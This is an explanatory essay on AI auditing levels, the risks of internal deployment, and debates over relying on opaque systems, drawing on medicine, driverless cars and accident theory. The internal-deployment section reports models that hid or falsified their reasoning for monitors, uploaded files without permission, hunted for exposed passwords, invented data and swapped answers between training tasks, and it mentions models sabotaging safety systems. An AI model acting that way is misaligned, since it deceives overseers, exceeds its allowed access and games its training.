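| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
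| 2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to internals, safety cases, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and any company process | Very sophisticated deception, unknown weaknesses in alignment methods |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspections at short notice and tamper-evident records of computing | Completely new ways to evade inspection |

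The levels measure confidence in the auditors' findings, not how safe the model is. An audit at the third level could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At the first level, a favourable finding might be that auditors spent three weeks querying a model and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is a much weaker claim than that the model can't help with them.

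Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought only the first level was immediately achievable, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the earliest examples. They expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They thought the top two levels, which still needed technical research, might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

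According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers at the end of 2025 could only send queries to a model, as any customer can. Companies took part voluntarily and could influence the timing and publication of the results. Testers relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes money, which gave them a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. They usually examined a model once, although companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the testers back.

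Review can also take longer than a release schedule allows. DeepMind's six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with the company. They spent about four person-months on a single round of comments. A company that plans to release a model in a few weeks is unlikely to wait that long, so reviewers would have to start while the model was still in training.

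Governments can do some of this testing, and might depend less on developers for money. Brundage and colleagues describe pilot projects with government institutes in the US and the UK, some of which tried deeper access, including to internal documents and models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company assesses risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. Lehane (2026), who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, from September, that the company wanted Congress to set mandatory national safety requirements tied to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. If the law required testing, developers could not choose whether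 to be tested, but government testers would still face the same technical limits as private ones.

### When the most capable models stay inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. It draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

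The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff at two large companies. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But some of the sources know the models far better than any outside auditor, and several of their concerns match what the companies have published.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

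OpenAI's incidents support Anthropic's point. In the six cases Fried and Sabin describe, models in training or internal use twice uploaded files to public websites without asking. One model searched public code for other people's exposed passwords to online services, and invented earnings data when it could not find what it needed. Others used a company software store to swap answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate. The Hugging Face breach also happened before any public release. Many security experts say basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, and OpenAI accepts that its controls were part of the problem. If so, better security may make internal use much safer, but the company has to put it in place well before release.

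A review at public release cannot prevent harm that a model has already caused during training or internal use. If half of the expected harm comes from those stages, even a perfect release review can prevent at most the other half. If the company never releases the model, the review prevents none of it. Some rules still concentrate on release. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that OpenAI deploys externally, but it covers those used internally only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

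An "internal" deployment can also be very large. DeepMind's safety case applied to internal use, and its reviewers could not tell whether that meant one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. An error that a model introduced into one of those products could reach the public even if no customer used the model.

Using a model internally can also weaken later safety decisions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how a model might damage a company's safety systems, either through sabotage or because staff rely on it too much and stop checking its work. If the company then used those systems to test the next model, its safety case could cite clean results from tests that no longer worked.

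## When is it reasonable to rely on a system nobody fully understands?

Doctors, engineers and companies usually have to decide whether to use a machine learning system before they fully understand it. Experts disagree about how much evidence is enough. Some would accept a good record of reliability. Others want models simple enough for people to understand, or want a simpler system placed between a neural network and anything it could damage.

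### When a record is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors can reasonably rely on an AI system that nobody can explain, provided careful trials have shown that it works. His examples were aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which they have used to steady patients' moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

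London adds that plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

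Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Suppose that among 10,000 patients with cancer, an opaque classifier misses 500 and a readable one misses 800. A hospital would need a very good reason to choose the readable one, because it would miss 300 more cancers.

His argument covers only tasks on which someone has tested the system. He wants regulators to limit each system to those tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and to recheck its accuracy as medical practice changes. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the same predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have turned those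 patients away.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a philosophical account of this kind of reliance, called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. In their account, a person has good reason to believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso today makes a good one tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable.

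Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the code and its results, agreement among differently built models, the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert judgement. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic gave very similar timing, although one's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. Each source needs evidence of its own reliability, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

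On this view, relying on a system takes more than high accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that these results gave them any justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face. He defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and a good record is only part of the evidence for that.

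This definition makes computational reliabilism more plausible but harder to apply to neural networks, because no theory can yet predict how they will behave on unfamiliar cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore treats reliability as a defeasible reason to act on a system's output, one that new evidence can overturn.

### Models that people can read

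Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read. Many people assume that such models are less accurate. Rudin replies that there is often no significant difference when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county it was about as accurate as these rules:

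1. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Predict one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
3. Predict one if the person has more than three previous offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A long list of factors also invites mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of 130 entries, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

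or 73%.

COMPAS is an imperfect example because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A more relevant example is a network that read X-rays and had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team could read the models, which helped them find problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

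Many developers compromise by keeping the opaque model and building a second one to explain it. Rudin objects that if the explanation always matched the original, the developer could use the explanation alone. If it matches only 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations don't match. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together, a claim that trials could test. An accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it, and *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends readable models on the grounds that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes.

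Rudin and London disagree less than it seems. Rudin's proposed law would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well, and London objects to readable models only where they perform worse. They mainly disagree about how often a readable model can match a black box. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box, but had worked mostly on problems such as criminal justice and credit risk. Nobody has a readable model that writes software as well as a large language model, so the proposed law would not stop a company from using a language model to write software. It could stop a court from using one to predict arrests if four lines of rules did just as well.

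### Guards around the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers need near-complete understanding of any component whose failure could be catastrophic, and that nobody can have this for a neural network. They would still use the network, but guard it with simpler components that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For example, a neural network might fly a drone, with ordinary navigation software taking over if the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace.

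Suppose the network issues a command that would take the drone out of the airspace once every 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to block one in 100,000 of those commands. The drone would then leave the airspace about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could support that figure without understanding the network, as long as the situations that cause the network to make errors don't also disable the guard.

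Guards are harder to build when they have to recognise things. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same software would have made the same mistake. A simple radar-operated brake would not depend on that software, but it might stop for harmless objects, and it can't prevent every type of crash.

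Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers of control, as in a nuclear power station. The station's ordinary controls keep the plant running efficiently, a second system intervenes if conditions start to become dangerous, and a thoroughly verified third system can shut the plant down. In a car, the second layer could use machine learning to avoid most hazards early, so that the crude emergency brake would seldom be needed.

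A general-purpose language model is much harder to guard. If someone asks it to rewrite an essay, a guard can't distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic about guarding products with a fixed purpose. A medical adviser built on a language model never needs to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so its developer can block such requests without judging who is asking.

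### Drugs, doctors and older machines

Aspirin's record is informative partly because human bodies change slowly, so old trials are still useful. One patient's bad reaction also rarely causes another's. Side effects mostly harm the person who takes the drug, a trial with a control group can reveal many of them, and regulators can withdraw the drug. To judge whether an AI system's record deserves similar weight, one can ask whether its conditions of use are stable, its failures are independent, the harm is limited and visible, and people can withdraw it.

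London also compares AI with human experts, whose judgement depends on associations in their brains that nobody can inspect. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation from a machine. But doctors who trained in different places make different mistakes, and a bad doctor can see only so many patients, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults.

The comparison with older machines is weaker. Most passengers don't understand lifts, but they rely on engineers who do. Even the engineers who build a large neural network don't fully understand it.

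The answers to the four questions vary a great deal between AI systems:

| Question | Diagnostic classifier | Driverless car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the conditions of use stable? | Mostly, until the scanners or patients change | Partly, within a chosen area | No, because users keep finding new tasks |
| Are failures independent? | Not between hospitals with the same model | Not between cars with the same software | Not between copies, and perhaps not between an agent and its AI monitor |
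| Is the harm limited and visible? | Limited for each scan, but often slow to appear | Usually local and obvious | It depends on what the agent can access |
| Can people withdraw it? | Yes, if enough doctors can still read scans | Yes, by stopping the fleet | Often, but not what it has already done |

The main difficulty with the classifier is noticing when it gets worse. Suppose it processes 50,000 scans a year, of which 500 show cancer, and a new scanner causes it to miss 10% of cancers instead of 5%. That is 25 more missed cancers a year. If doctors recheck a random 2% of the scans, they will see only about ten cancers, and the expected number of misses among them will rise from 0.5 to 1, so the hospital would probably not notice the change. The hospital would do better to test the classifier on known cancers whenever it changes a scanner, and to follow up patients whose scans were marked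 as clear.

With those precautions, London's approach suits a classifier that advises a doctor. Blackman reviewed the debate over explainability in medicine and found the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

Good average performance isn't enough to justify relying on a driverless car, because the car acts before anyone can check its decision. Waymo's record mainly supports using its cars on the kinds of street where they have already driven, so operators should limit where the cars drive and add safeguards. Crashes are hard to hide, which helps regulators decide when to stop a fleet.

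For a general-purpose agent, the answers depend less on the model than on the permissions its user grants. An agent that reads expense claims and suggests which ones to query is much like the classifier. If the same agent can also pay the claims, change the accounting software and email suppliers, a mistake could spread before anyone notices it. Relying on the agent is more reasonable when users narrow its task and require approval for anything they can't undo. These limits make the agent less useful, because much of its value comes from acting without supervision.

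### Accidents that nobody foresaw

A system can fail as a whole even if each component passes these checks. The sociologist Charles Perrow reached this conclusion after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene.

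Such an accident can happen without any part breaking. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal when they extended during descent. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed even though the legs, software and engines had all worked as specified.

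AI agents could interact in the same way. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent won't pay for bandages until they arrive, and the supplier's agent won't send them until the hospital pays. The hospital runs out of bandages even though both agents are following their instructions.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity and can encourage people to take risks. Managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 partly because they believed a backup seal would hold if the main one failed. When the main seal failed, it caused the backup to fail too.

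Other researchers replied by studying high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work but rarely have accidents. They found that people on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control treated small failures as warnings and distrusted simple explanations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could abort a landing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends similar habits to AI researchers.

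Leveson and colleagues think both sides claimed too much. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners rarely crashed. Mining, which he classed as more loosely coupled, has a much worse safety record. The high-reliability organisations had unusual advantages. They knew almost everything technical about their work, their methods changed slowly, and safety was often their main purpose. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather without losing much.

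AI developers have incomplete knowledge of their models, change them often and compete to release them. The habits of an aircraft carrier crew would probably still help developers, but the crew's safety record is poor evidence of how well those habits would work at an AI company.

Leveson and colleagues also point out that engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A company could similarly hold an agent's payments for a day or stop agents from giving each other new tasks.

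Such measures take time, so managers will be tempted to relax them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how people come to see breaking a safety rule as normal when no disaster follows. It cites a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found this pattern in each of these industries. Researchers may be more likely to study organisations with safety problems, so the review is better evidence that the pattern occurs across industries than that it occurs in most organisations.

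### When the worst case dominates

The more severe the possible harm, the less a good record can justify reliance. Suppose a company has measured the benefit of releasing an agent at $200 million a year. It can't exclude a one in 1,000 chance each year that the agent will cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance really is that high, the expected result is

$200 million − (1/1,000 × $1 trillion) = −$800 million

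a year. The company would break even only if the chance were one in 5,000. Measuring the benefit more precisely would not help, because the decision depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured. If the worst possible disaster cost $10 billion, the same one in 1,000 chance would reduce the expected benefit by only $10 million, and the company could reasonably go ahead.

This reasoning could be used to forbid any new technology, since nobody could have excluded every small chance of disaster before the first vaccine or railway. The company can't exclude a one in 1,000 chance, but that doesn't mean the chance is that high. If it were one in a million, the expected loss would be only $1 million. The same arithmetic could also be used to argue that the agent must be released, by imagining a disaster that only the agent would prevent. Leveson and colleagues note that we lack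 complete technical knowledge of most high-risk systems, and that society is usually unwilling to wait decades for it.

One reply is that extreme caution makes sense only for irreversible harm. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning from failures when the harm is tolerable, but not when it could be irreversible or threaten humanity's existence. This standard would not have prohibited vaccines, because doctors could try them on a few people and stop if something went wrong.

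Developers can also release a system in stages. If a trial with 1,000 customers limited the worst loss to $1 billion, a one in 1,000 chance of that loss would mean an expected loss of $1 million, and the trial would provide evidence for the next stage. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version of this for systems that engineers already have strong reasons to think free of faults. About 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could support confidence in the next 100,000 hours of use, and those hours would then support a wider release. They acknowledge that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable at the start. Staging does little if a single copy can do all the damage, as with an agent that could shut down a power grid while working for its first customer.

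Waiting can also do harm. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If driverless cars could replace all human drivers and cut deaths by a tenth, each year of delay would mean about 4,000 more deaths. But a company can often release a safer system by waiting. Suppose six more months of work on the trillion-dollar agent would halve the chance of disaster, but cost $100 million in lost benefits. If the chance is one in 1,000, halving it saves $500 million a year and the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is one in a million, halving it saves only $500,000 a year, and the company would need some other reason to wait.

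### Disputes about facts and about acceptable risk

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Rudin and London could compare the best readable model with the best opaque one for each medical decision. Engineers could measure how many hazards a simple guard detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Whether a good record will continue in new conditions is also a question of fact, though it is harder to test. Bloomfield and Rushby demand understanding largely because they think a record alone can't show that a failure is extremely rare.

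People can agree on how many deaths a system would cause and still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, on Germany's roughly 3,200 road deaths a year. Diess thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even 320. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would welcome such cars, since they would save nearly 2,900 lives a year. Someone else could object that a company should not profit from a machine that kills people who never agreed to the risk.

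People can disagree about courts in the same way. One person may think a defendant has a right to see the rule behind a prediction, even if a secret rule is slightly more accurate, while another may care more about preventing crime. One of Rudin's readable rules would classify every man aged 18 to 20 in the data as likely to be arrested, which many people would consider unfair. But a defendant who can read that rule can challenge it in court.
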